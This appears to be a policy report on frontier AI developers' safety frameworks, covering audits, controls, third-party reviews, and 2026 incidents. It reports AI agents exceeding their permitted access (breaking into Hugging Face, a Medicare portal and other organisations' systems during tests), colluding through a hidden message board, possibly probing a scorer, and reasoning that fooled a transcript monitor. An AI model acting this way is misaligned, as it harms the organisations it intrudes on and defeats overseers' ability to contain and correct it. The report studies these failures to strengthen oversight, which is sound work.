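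OpenAI published its policy for reporting misconduct in October 2024, after a series of scandals. As of December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published either no such policy or only fragments of one. Staff at those companies may have good channels for raising concerns, but outsiders can't judge them. Even Anthropic's published policy covered only breaches of its scaling policy, and the company handled other misconduct under unpublished rules.

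AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happened to the people who made them. This would help, but a year without reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nobody broke the rules or that people didn't trust the reporting channel.

### What internal audit would add

An internal audit function tests a company's controls and reports to the board, and it can do so without waiting for a complaint. According to Gomez and colleagues, Schuett (2024) was among the first to argue that such a function could help AI developers. He also warned that audits could interfere with releases, that the work needs highly specialised knowledge, and that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company still run by its founders.

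Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels:

| Level | What auditors test | Cost | Friction with releases | How fast findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal the model's real abilities and its filters resist attack | High | High | Fast |
| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in daily use | Medium | Medium | Moderately fast |
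| Governance | Whether the right people decide, with the right information, and follow the framework | Low | Low | Slowly |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons for them are plausible. Attackers keep finding new ways around a model's filters, so a month-old test result may already be wrong. Testing the model also requires scarce specialists and can delay a release, although developers already pay outsiders to do some of it. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of the system-level work, and access controls and logs change less often. Governance audits rely mainly on interviews and documents.

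An audit that only checks a company's documents is the cheapest kind, but it can also be the most misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit agency that had risk registers and incident policies but didn't patch known flaws, which attackers exploited in 2017.

The contractors' filters would have been a good test of each level of audit. A model-level audit might have found that the classifiers worked well, and a governance-level audit might have found that sensible people were in charge of them. A system-level audit had the best chance of finding the gap, but only if the auditors started with a list of every route to the model. If they had started with the logs, they would have missed the gap however many records they sampled, because the setting kept the contractors' traffic out of them.

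Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company, who brings in outside specialists when needed. Internal auditors can examine secret material without sending it to another firm, while outsiders add expertise and credibility. The company's own safety staff are the obvious hires for the internal team, but they would need a break before auditing any controls they had helped to build. A company can also begin with outsiders, as the British bank Monzo did. It outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024.

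Companies in other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year. An AI developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release about three between audits. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest more frequent audits for the highest risks and after serious incidents, rapid reviews of six to eight weeks, and continuous automated checks. Too many audits would take time away from safety tests, since the staff who answer the auditors' questions often also run those tests.

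It isn't clear that any frontier developer has an internal audit function that covers its safety framework. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers obtained assurance about compliance with their frameworks, as opposed to tests of particular models and safeguards. Google DeepMind's parent company and Meta are publicly listed, and internal audit is standard at listed companies, but a team that audits the accounts doesn't necessarily know about or examine the tests of whether a model could help someone build biological weapons.

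Anthropic has something close to an internal auditor. Version 3.4 of its safety framework requires the company to review its own implementation "regularly", but doesn't specify how often, who does the review or who reads the result. This is in addition to a roughly yearly check of procedure by an outside firm. Anthropic also had an internal Stress-Testing Team review a pilot risk report, including the parts removed before publication, and made some edits in response (Anthropic, 2025). This is a useful way to challenge a draft, but an internal auditor would also choose what to examine and take the findings to the board.

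In August 2026, Anthropic gave a similar job to one of its models. According to The Next Web, the model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and took 24 minutes to review the draft Risk Report. It wrote that the section it reviewed was candid and largely faithful, but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an important incident. Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

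A reviewer that can read that much in 24 minutes is worth having. But, as the model's own output noted, a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, so it might share any flaw that made them untrustworthy. Anthropic could better judge the value of such reviews by planting a few errors in a draft and counting how many the model finds.

### Turning a sentence into a control

A person or program checking compliance needs a definite requirement to check against. A few sentences in Anthropic's policy are almost specific enough to use as written. For example, version 3.4 requires a Risk Report to describe the company's position as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August, exactly 30 days later, so it met this requirement.

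Most of the important sentences need more work. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", with exemptions for trusted users. In March 2026, an engineer could have sincerely believed that the company was doing this. An auditor could turn the sentence into a control, a specific check whose result doesn't depend on who carries it out. One possible version is:

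| Part of the control | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Every exchange with a covered model goes through the classifiers unless the user belongs to an exempt group |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of the classifiers |
| Evidence from tests | Each day, a program sends 20 harmful requests that the original classifiers blocked along every route to the model |
| Evidence from counts | For each route, the number of exchanges that the model's servers handled and the number that the classifiers screened |
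| Evidence for exemptions | For each exempt group, who approved it, how the company vetted its members, where the logs are and when the exemption ends |
| Pass condition | Every other route blocks all 20 requests, its two counts differ by less than 0.1%, and every exemption is current and has working logs |
| After a failure | The owner closes the route that day, and someone from another team later checks the repair |

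The first count has to come from the servers because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs. If both counts had come from the logs, they would have matched even though the filters were off.

The pass condition also has to apply to each route separately. The contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day. If the company's models handled a billion a day in total, the contractors accounted for 0.04% of them. Under a rule that the classifiers must screen 99.9% of all exchanges, the company would have passed every day for eleven months, but it would have failed on the first day if the rule had applied to each route.

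This control checks only that the classifiers are on and still block some old requests. Staff would have to change the 20 requests regularly, or the team might end up with classifiers that are good at blocking only those 20. To check that the current classifiers are "at least as robust" as the original ones, Anthropic would need a second control, in which skilled attackers try to get past both sets. Anthropic could pass both controls every day even if the original classifiers had never been good enough.

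### Six policies in one year

A control also has to match the policy that was in force at the time. Anyone who reviews Anthropic's conduct in 2026 needs at least six texts:

| Version | In force during 2026 | Days | What changed for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 January to 23 February | 54 | The starting point, with required safeguards for each threshold |
| 3.0 | 24 February to 1 April | 37 | A complete rewrite that added Risk Reports and a roadmap |
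| 3.1 | 2 to 28 April | 27 | A clearer threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April to 25 May | 27 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must get regular briefings |
| 3.3 | 26 May to 7 July | 43 | A new threshold for novel weapons and different rules for updates between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | From 8 July | 177, if it lasts all year | A narrower automated-research threshold, coverage dates for Risk Reports and fewer required readers of the unredacted text |

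The result of a compliance check can depend on which version of the policy applies. If Anthropic had shared an unredacted Risk Report with only 200 employees in June, it would have broken its policy, which then required it to share the report with all staff who had regular clearance. From 8 July, sharing it with 200 employees was enough to meet the requirement.

Some duties stayed much the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that procedural commitments in the first policy, such as appointing a scaling officer, continued through version 2.2. Version 3.4 still requires an officer, so a reviewer can compare the company's compliance with that duty from year to year, but not its compliance with the old commitment to pause.

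The contractors' filters were off while versions 2.2, 3.0 and probably 3.1 were in force. Version 2.2 required these safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has been allowed to depart from the practices in its Risk Reports if it reports noteworthy departures, and it reported this one in August. The same gap could therefore have been a breach in January but acceptable in March, as long as the company disclosed it later.

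When a framework has been amended, a reviewer can date each event and check it against the text in force that day. The reviewer could also list every case in which an amendment allowed something the previous version had forbidden. The list would probably be short enough for the board to go through in one meeting, asking whether each change had made the company safer or only made the rule easier to meet.

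## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about enforcement?

During 2026, AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves using software tools, repeatedly got into computer systems they had no permission to use. Many of these incidents happened while developers were testing how well an agent could attack computers, so that they could choose safeguards for its release. Developers had turned off some of the usual safeguards for these tests so that refusals wouldn't hide the agent's ability. Some of the danger therefore came from carrying out the safety framework.

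### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The company's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes three earlier occasions when OpenAI staff saw similar behaviour.

In late May, a team noticed agents leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again early the next day.

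These warnings reached different people. One team had seen such a board in May, and responders had connected one to the test in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings as well as to notice them.

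It isn't clear that the on-call staff broke a rule on 27 June. OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but in August it was still defining which behaviours staff must escalate, who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. A compliance reviewer might have found, correctly, that staff received the alert, investigated it and made a decision.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face because it was worried that the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to a test run, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

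The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's own systems.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

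METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. METR's report did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs, so it can't settle whether staff should have stopped the test in June. The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, but it is fairly credible because it makes the company look bad.

The test was also flawed, because no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 make up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. METR notes that it can be hard to tell whether a task is possible. Still, OpenAI could have excluded the tasks that no model had ever solved, although this would also have removed some that were merely hard.

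OpenAI explains the attack as agents looking for the answers online, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would do little to prevent another attack.

### A misunderstanding with a contractor

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests built by Irregular, an outside firm. The test instructions said that the models had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they did have access, and neither company had noticed.

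In the most serious of the three cases, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic says both companies could have checked the connection before the tests or read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Each may have assumed that the other had done so. In a letter of 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar asked again whether anyone had seen unexpected network traffic before the review and who, if anyone, was responsible for checking the logs. Anthropic's earlier reply hadn't answered the first question.

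Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its records since April, but the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests.

Sampling was a poor way to find these cases because they involved only six of the 141,006 test runs in the review. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Checking the network connection before each set of tests would have taken less effort and been much more reliable, because it would have revealed the fault before any model did harm.

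In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that even its full review had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the four.

The search that missed the fourth incident had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. A list of every test environment would have been a better starting point, both for that search and for finding the contractors' missing filters. Casar's letter had also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the first three incidents were the only ones, a week before the company disclosed the fourth.

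Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, withdrew this claim. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

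A company that discloses quickly will sometimes get the cause wrong, and that is better than making victims wait for a complete analysis. But the first explanation influences what the company fixes first. If Anthropic had kept to its July explanation, it might have fixed the network settings and paid less attention to how the models behaved.

### From event to disclosure

The Australian government waited much longer for news than Hugging Face did. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and between 10 and 40 days after finding out.

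California's lawsuit against OpenAI refers to non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint mentions foreign government databases with sensitive health information, which is probably the same incident.

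The table also includes an incident from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and cases involving Meta and Google models in Irregular's tests. "Unconfirmed" means there is no reliable date.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer or tester | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model, fourth incident | January | After a search that began in August | By 9 September | 9 September |
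| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but one organisation could not be reached | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic model in a UK AI Security Institute test | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 4 August |
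| OpenAI research model, outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | Unconfirmed | September |
| Meta and Google models in Irregular's tests | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Scheduled reviews found none of the incidents for which the table gives a discovery date and the reason for the discovery is known. Hugging Face detected its intruder itself, and a monitoring alert then led OpenAI to discover the connection. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and METR's request for transcripts led to the discovery of the fourth incident. Without the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have found its own incidents for months.

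These cases also show a weakness in fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected people to complain. Hugging Face could raise an alarm because its security staff spotted the attack. The organisations in Anthropic's tests couldn't complain about break-ins they didn't know about. They depended on the developer to find the break-ins and tell them.

The public record is probably incomplete too. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public but told investigators about more than 80 in which it lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, they were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the complaint. Some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial. Outsiders could interpret the difference more easily if OpenAI published a rule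 for which incidents it discloses.

### Pausing, watching and starting again

OpenAI's first fix was to shut down the research model behind most of the attack. By 23 July, staff reported that all work with that family of models had stopped. On 25 July the company halted all training and use of the model and its derivatives. OpenAI learned that the 23 July report was wrong only because someone kept checking and, on 29 July, found another version from the same family still in use. The company shut that version down too.

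OpenAI also paused other training in August and held back its largest planned run while it checked its safeguards. The pauses reduced the immediate danger and gave staff time to make repairs. Only a test after the work restarts can show whether the repairs worked.

OpenAI then extended its monitoring. Before July, it had mostly watched employees' use of coding agents and watched research less closely. It now aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools, including training and tests. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

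That estimate is plausible but doesn't address the main problem in June. An alert had already reached people two weeks before the attack, and they let the test continue. The 30-minute rule for pausing work after a severe alert is therefore a more important fix than the extra alerts.

Fortune (2026) described the pause after those 30 minutes as automatic. OpenAI's technical report says staff are "expected" to carry it out, and that the company was still working on software to end a test when nobody answers. Much of the report's repair plan was also unfinished. Under "Changes made" headings, it lists tools that OpenAI was developing and access that it was still restricting.

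An incident on 20 September tested the repairs early. According to California's complaint, a research model got out of its closed environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people intervened. If that is right, detection had improved greatly since the spring but the response had not. The 30-minute rule should have stopped the run much sooner.

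METR and Redwood, two outside reviewers, also found several flaws in the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, published on 22 October, reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. ITPro reports that METR, one of OpenAI's new embedded assessors, is due to assess the monitoring of the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

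Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests for several weeks and its internal ones briefly. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company built a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new practices. These include checking before every test that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. Anthropic then let outside testing resume.

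The new practices address the misunderstanding with Irregular directly. But Anthropic asked its partners to "commit" to them, and a commitment isn't evidence that anyone checks the connection. Anthropic could ask for the result of each check before giving the tester access to a model.

Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to add live monitoring and strengthen its closed environments. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold until they had a human review or a better monitor.

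Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents it already knew about. The live system caught them reliably. A second system, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the case of the harmful software package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this useful result, but staff built the monitors after studying these incidents, so new incidents will be a harder test.

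| Repair | Was it finished? | Did anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: shut down the research model's family | Reported on 23 July, but another version was in use until 29 July | The later discovery showed that the first report was wrong |
| OpenAI: wider monitoring and the 30-minute rule | Still expanding in late August | On 20 September, detection was fast but the run continued for two hours, according to California |
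| OpenAI: fix the flaws that METR and Redwood found | Yes for production safeguards, according to OpenAI | The reviewers hadn't verified the fixes by 22 October |
| Anthropic: live blocking in cyber tests | In use by 31 August | Yes, on known incidents |
| Anthropic: new practices for outside testers | In place when outside tests resumed, according to Anthropic | Unconfirmed |

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in early April, more than three months before it found the incidents. The move was therefore not a response to them, although accounts of Anthropic's response often include it and Axios described it alongside the pauses.

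The reassignment was a large safety effort that missed the hazard. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic later wrote that the effort had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Because the criteria covered other systems, the teams could meet every one while models in Irregular's tests were online, and a compliance review of those criteria would have found no violations.

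### Poor rules or poor execution?

OpenAI's defence is that the problem isn't specific to OpenAI. Its spokesman called it "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. There is good evidence for this. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and OpenAI's mistakes played no part when Anthropic's models attacked real targets.

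But a common problem can still have different causes. OpenAI received several alerts and didn't stop the work, while Anthropic apparently received none because it wasn't watching those tests closely enough. Anthropic, Meta and Google also shared a contractor, whose test environments could have contributed to all of their cases, so those cases are weaker evidence of a problem across the industry. Incidents at other companies also don't explain why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

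Another explanation is that the frameworks were adequate and people failed to carry them out. At OpenAI, different staff knew about the message board, the June alert and the damage to the shared service, but nobody connected them in time. Anthropic planned to keep the models offline, but somebody left a connection open. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

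Such mistakes are easy to make when most alerts are false. Suppose a monitor watches 20,000 agents, ten of which are doing something dangerous. If it flags all ten and 1% of the others, it will raise about 210 alerts, of which about 200 are false. Staff who dismiss every alert will be right 95% of the time. Training staff to be more careful would help less than a rule that pauses an agent's work while they investigate. The company would then have to accept about 200 unnecessary pauses or build a better monitor.

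The third explanation, which fits the evidence best, is that the frameworks concentrated on releases and gave too little attention to testing and internal use. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Both companies say the safeguards on their public products would have blocked or flagged much of what the agents did. In OpenAI's experiments, putting the models in the public ChatGPT setup could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack the test infrastructure. The companies had therefore protected the public better from their released models than from the ones they were still testing.

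A test of hacking ability has to run without the filters that make a model refuse, but it can still use a monitor that only stops the model from leaving the test. Both companies added this kind of monitoring within weeks. They could have done so earlier without making the results much less useful, although a model that notices the monitor may behave differently.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already covered loss of control when the June alert came, but the company seems to have had no instruction for the person who received the alert. Anthropic's testing had a similar gap, because its pre-release checks had never included a cyber exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of real and simulated clues.

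Poor execution matters more in the Hugging Face case than in the others, because staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. Even without a written rule, they could have kept testing paused until they understood how the agents were communicating. Staff resumed testing two days later, and OpenAI's subsequent plan to define who may approve a restart suggests that no clear rule prohibited this. If the framework had required approval from someone outside the testing team, that person could have asked what the agents had been writing to one another.

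## What can outside reviewers verify?

An outside reviewer could also have looked into what OpenAI's agents were writing to one another before the Hugging Face attack, but only with access to the messages and to the employees who knew about them. Developers mostly decide how much access outsiders get.

### Checking a company against its own framework

In a third-party compliance review, an independent outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. When Homewood and colleagues made the case for such reviews in 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to them. Homewood and colleagues expect staff to follow a framework more closely if someone is going to check, and they expect the results to reassure the board, the public and other developers. Credible published reviews would also give developers useful information about each other.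 Anthropic's promises to delay a model, for example, depend on what it knows about its competitors' safeguards, and it admits that it will often know too little.

No existing type of reviewer has all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), which audited every company in the S&P 500 in 2017, know how to run a compliance review and keep a client's secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, understand the risks but have small staffs and, as of 2025, had never done a compliance review. Law firms are good at interviewing people and gathering evidence. Legal privilege can also keep their findings confidential, which the company will value more than the public will.

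Homewood and colleagues, at least one of whom worked at the evaluator METR, therefore like the idea of an accounting firm that subcontracts the technical work to an evaluator. The combination makes sense, but it could leave nobody clearly responsible for a missed problem, as happened when three organisations handled the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

Reviewers can learn very different things depending on the evidence they see. Homewood and colleagues sort it into four tiers, which are easiest to understand through an example such as OpenAI's alert of 27 June:

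- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, would have shown that OpenAI had a response plan for AI safety incidents.
- Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and request tickets, would have shown that staff received the alert and advised that the test could continue.
- Operational evidence, such as interviews and staff messages, could have revealed that another team had seen agents leaving one another messages in May.
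- Technical evidence, such as system logs, would have included what the agents wrote.

A reviewer with only the first two tiers could easily have concluded that the response plan was working.

The reviewer also has to turn the framework's general promises into controls that can pass or fail. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a promise to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. They break it into five controls: two named people monitor the safety case, the on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents, product managers sort user feedback, staff review possible threats every quarter, and the team meets after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of these. If one of the five has lapsed, testing two gives a 40% chance of finding it.

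But a company could pass all five even if its safety case were wrong, because none of them requires anyone to compare the safety case with the model's behavior. Someone also has to review whether the controls are adequate.

Homewood and colleagues describe a minimalist and a comprehensive version of the whole exercise, with a middle version between them:

| Question | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
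|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| What do they see? | Structural evidence | All four tiers |
| What do they check against? | The framework's own wording | A detailed set of controls |
| What does the company publish? | That a review took place | A summary, with detailed results for key groups such as government bodies |
| Do bad findings delay anything? | No | Yes, certain work waits until the company complies in key areas |
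| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

They think that leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the middle version as a first attempt. The minimalist version would verify very little. An accountant would read charts and minutes at a time that suited the company, and the public would learn only that the review had taken place. This version might be worth doing once, as practice for a fuller review.

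Even the comprehensive version leaves some important decisions with the company. The company could define the key areas in advance and accept only the findings it agrees with, so it could avoid a delay by disputing one. A board committee would be a better judge of such disputes. The company also chooses and pays the reviewer. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more honestly after researchers changed that arrangement and had someone re-check the readings.

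Another problem with a yearly schedule is that staff may tidy up when they expect a visit. Homewood and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage if the review comes just before a major release, since staff will then be most careful when the risk is highest. Companies are likely to resist because such a review could delay the release. A yearly review plus one before any release that crosses a new threshold is probably a reasonable compromise.

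### Objections to letting outsiders in

Outsiders can leak or misuse what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties had caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access the data of Capital One, an American bank. Companies can reduce this danger by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and making them read sensitive documents in a secure room. Checking whether staff ran a test on time also rarely requires a copy of the model's weights, which are the most valuable thing to steal.

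Reviews also cost money and take up managers' time, and some of this burden is the same for a small company as for a large one. A company can save time by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and by checking its own compliance first. This objection has some force for small developers but little for OpenAI or Anthropic.

A more serious problem is that a pass can give false comfort, because a reviewer who wants to keep a large client has a reason to pass it. Suppose 70% of developers follow their frameworks, and a reviewer passes all of them and half of the rest. A pass then raises the probability that a developer is complying from 70% to 82%. If the reviewer instead passes 90% of the non-compliant developers, a pass raises it only to 72%, although the developer's press release would look the same in both cases.

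Homewood and colleagues reply that reviewers have a reputation to protect and that a company can avoid hiring a firm that also sells it other services. Both points help, though a client may not want a reviewer known for toughness. Vague promises also create false comfort, since almost any conduct can satisfy them. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the commitments that were too vague to judge. Publishing that list would take little effort and might embarrass companies into writing clearer commitments.

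Employees may also withhold information from reviewers. They may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or own shares that will be worth more if the model is released on time. A lawyer may have warned them that written evidence of a known danger could help someone sue the company. Anonymous surveys can help, as can a plain explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow staff to tell a reviewer. Private interviews can also help, but only if the reviewer can choose whom to interview.

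### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has arrangements for two kinds of outside review. In one, a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes this as a check of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might confirm that the board received a Risk Report without assessing whether the report was right. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result or to delay any work because of it.

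The second kind is closer to an adequacy review. Outside experts read a private version of a Risk Report and publish their opinion of its reasoning, its estimate of the risk and the parts Anthropic removed before publication. Anthropic calls this an experiment and says it is working to make it a regular practice.

For now, outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the automated-research threshold) and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. Redactions are significant if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report's conclusions. The scaling officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that redactions are significant, which is a good rule because the others don't have to agree.

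The condition about the model became harder to apply in November 2026, when Anthropic declared the threshold met but said its newest released model probably hadn't met it on its own. The company could therefore argue that its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, doesn't cover a highly capable model and so needs no outside review. In its summary of plans for that threshold, Anthropic promises a review by at least one "disinterested external party" and doesn't mention redactions. But it describes the summary in a footnote as an overview that adds no separate plans.

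The Trust could settle the matter by requesting a review itself. Anthropic amended the policy on 29 April 2026 to let the Trust request a public or private review of a whole report or a section, whatever the model's abilities. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, though Anthropic's management still proposes them after consulting the board.

Reviewers must know a lot about testing for dangerous abilities, including how a test can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors also must not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic adds that it shouldn't choose a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies.

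That last requirement is hard to meet in such a small field. METR is an obvious candidate, and *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists reviews of developers' risk assessments as part of METR's work. METR accepts no payment for this work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to models. Of the 15 evaluation reports on METR's list, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR would therefore have far less to report if the American developers stopped cooperating.

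Before giving a Risk Report to outside reviewers, Anthropic may remove only what the law requires or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. Being sensitive isn't a sufficient reason. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers as long as at least one sees each part. This makes it easier to find experts, but an argument can fail because two parts of the report don't fit together, and a biologist who reads only the chapter on weapons won't notice, so at least one reviewer should read the whole report.

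Reviewers are also free to publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They can say whether a redaction hides something relevant to a disagreement.

The timing of the reviews is weaker. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the scaling officer have normally approved the report and decided what to do. A critical review could shame the company into changing its decision but wouldn't delay it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

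The reviewers also mainly judge a document. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions, but the policy gives them no right to inspect its systems or interview staff. Anthropic's February report omitted the platforms where contractors had been using its models without filters. An outsider who read the whole report would probably have missed the gap too, because the people who wrote it hadn't thought of those platforms as a source of risk.

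### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models for years, usually around the time of a release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, that it had given testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says such work is meant to confirm, or add evidence to, the company's claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards.

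METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't tell whether the post would have been different without this requirement.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the announcements quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* give the main terms.

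| Assessor | Task | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
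| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests missed | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its behaviour and monitoring records for that run | Terms unconfirmed |
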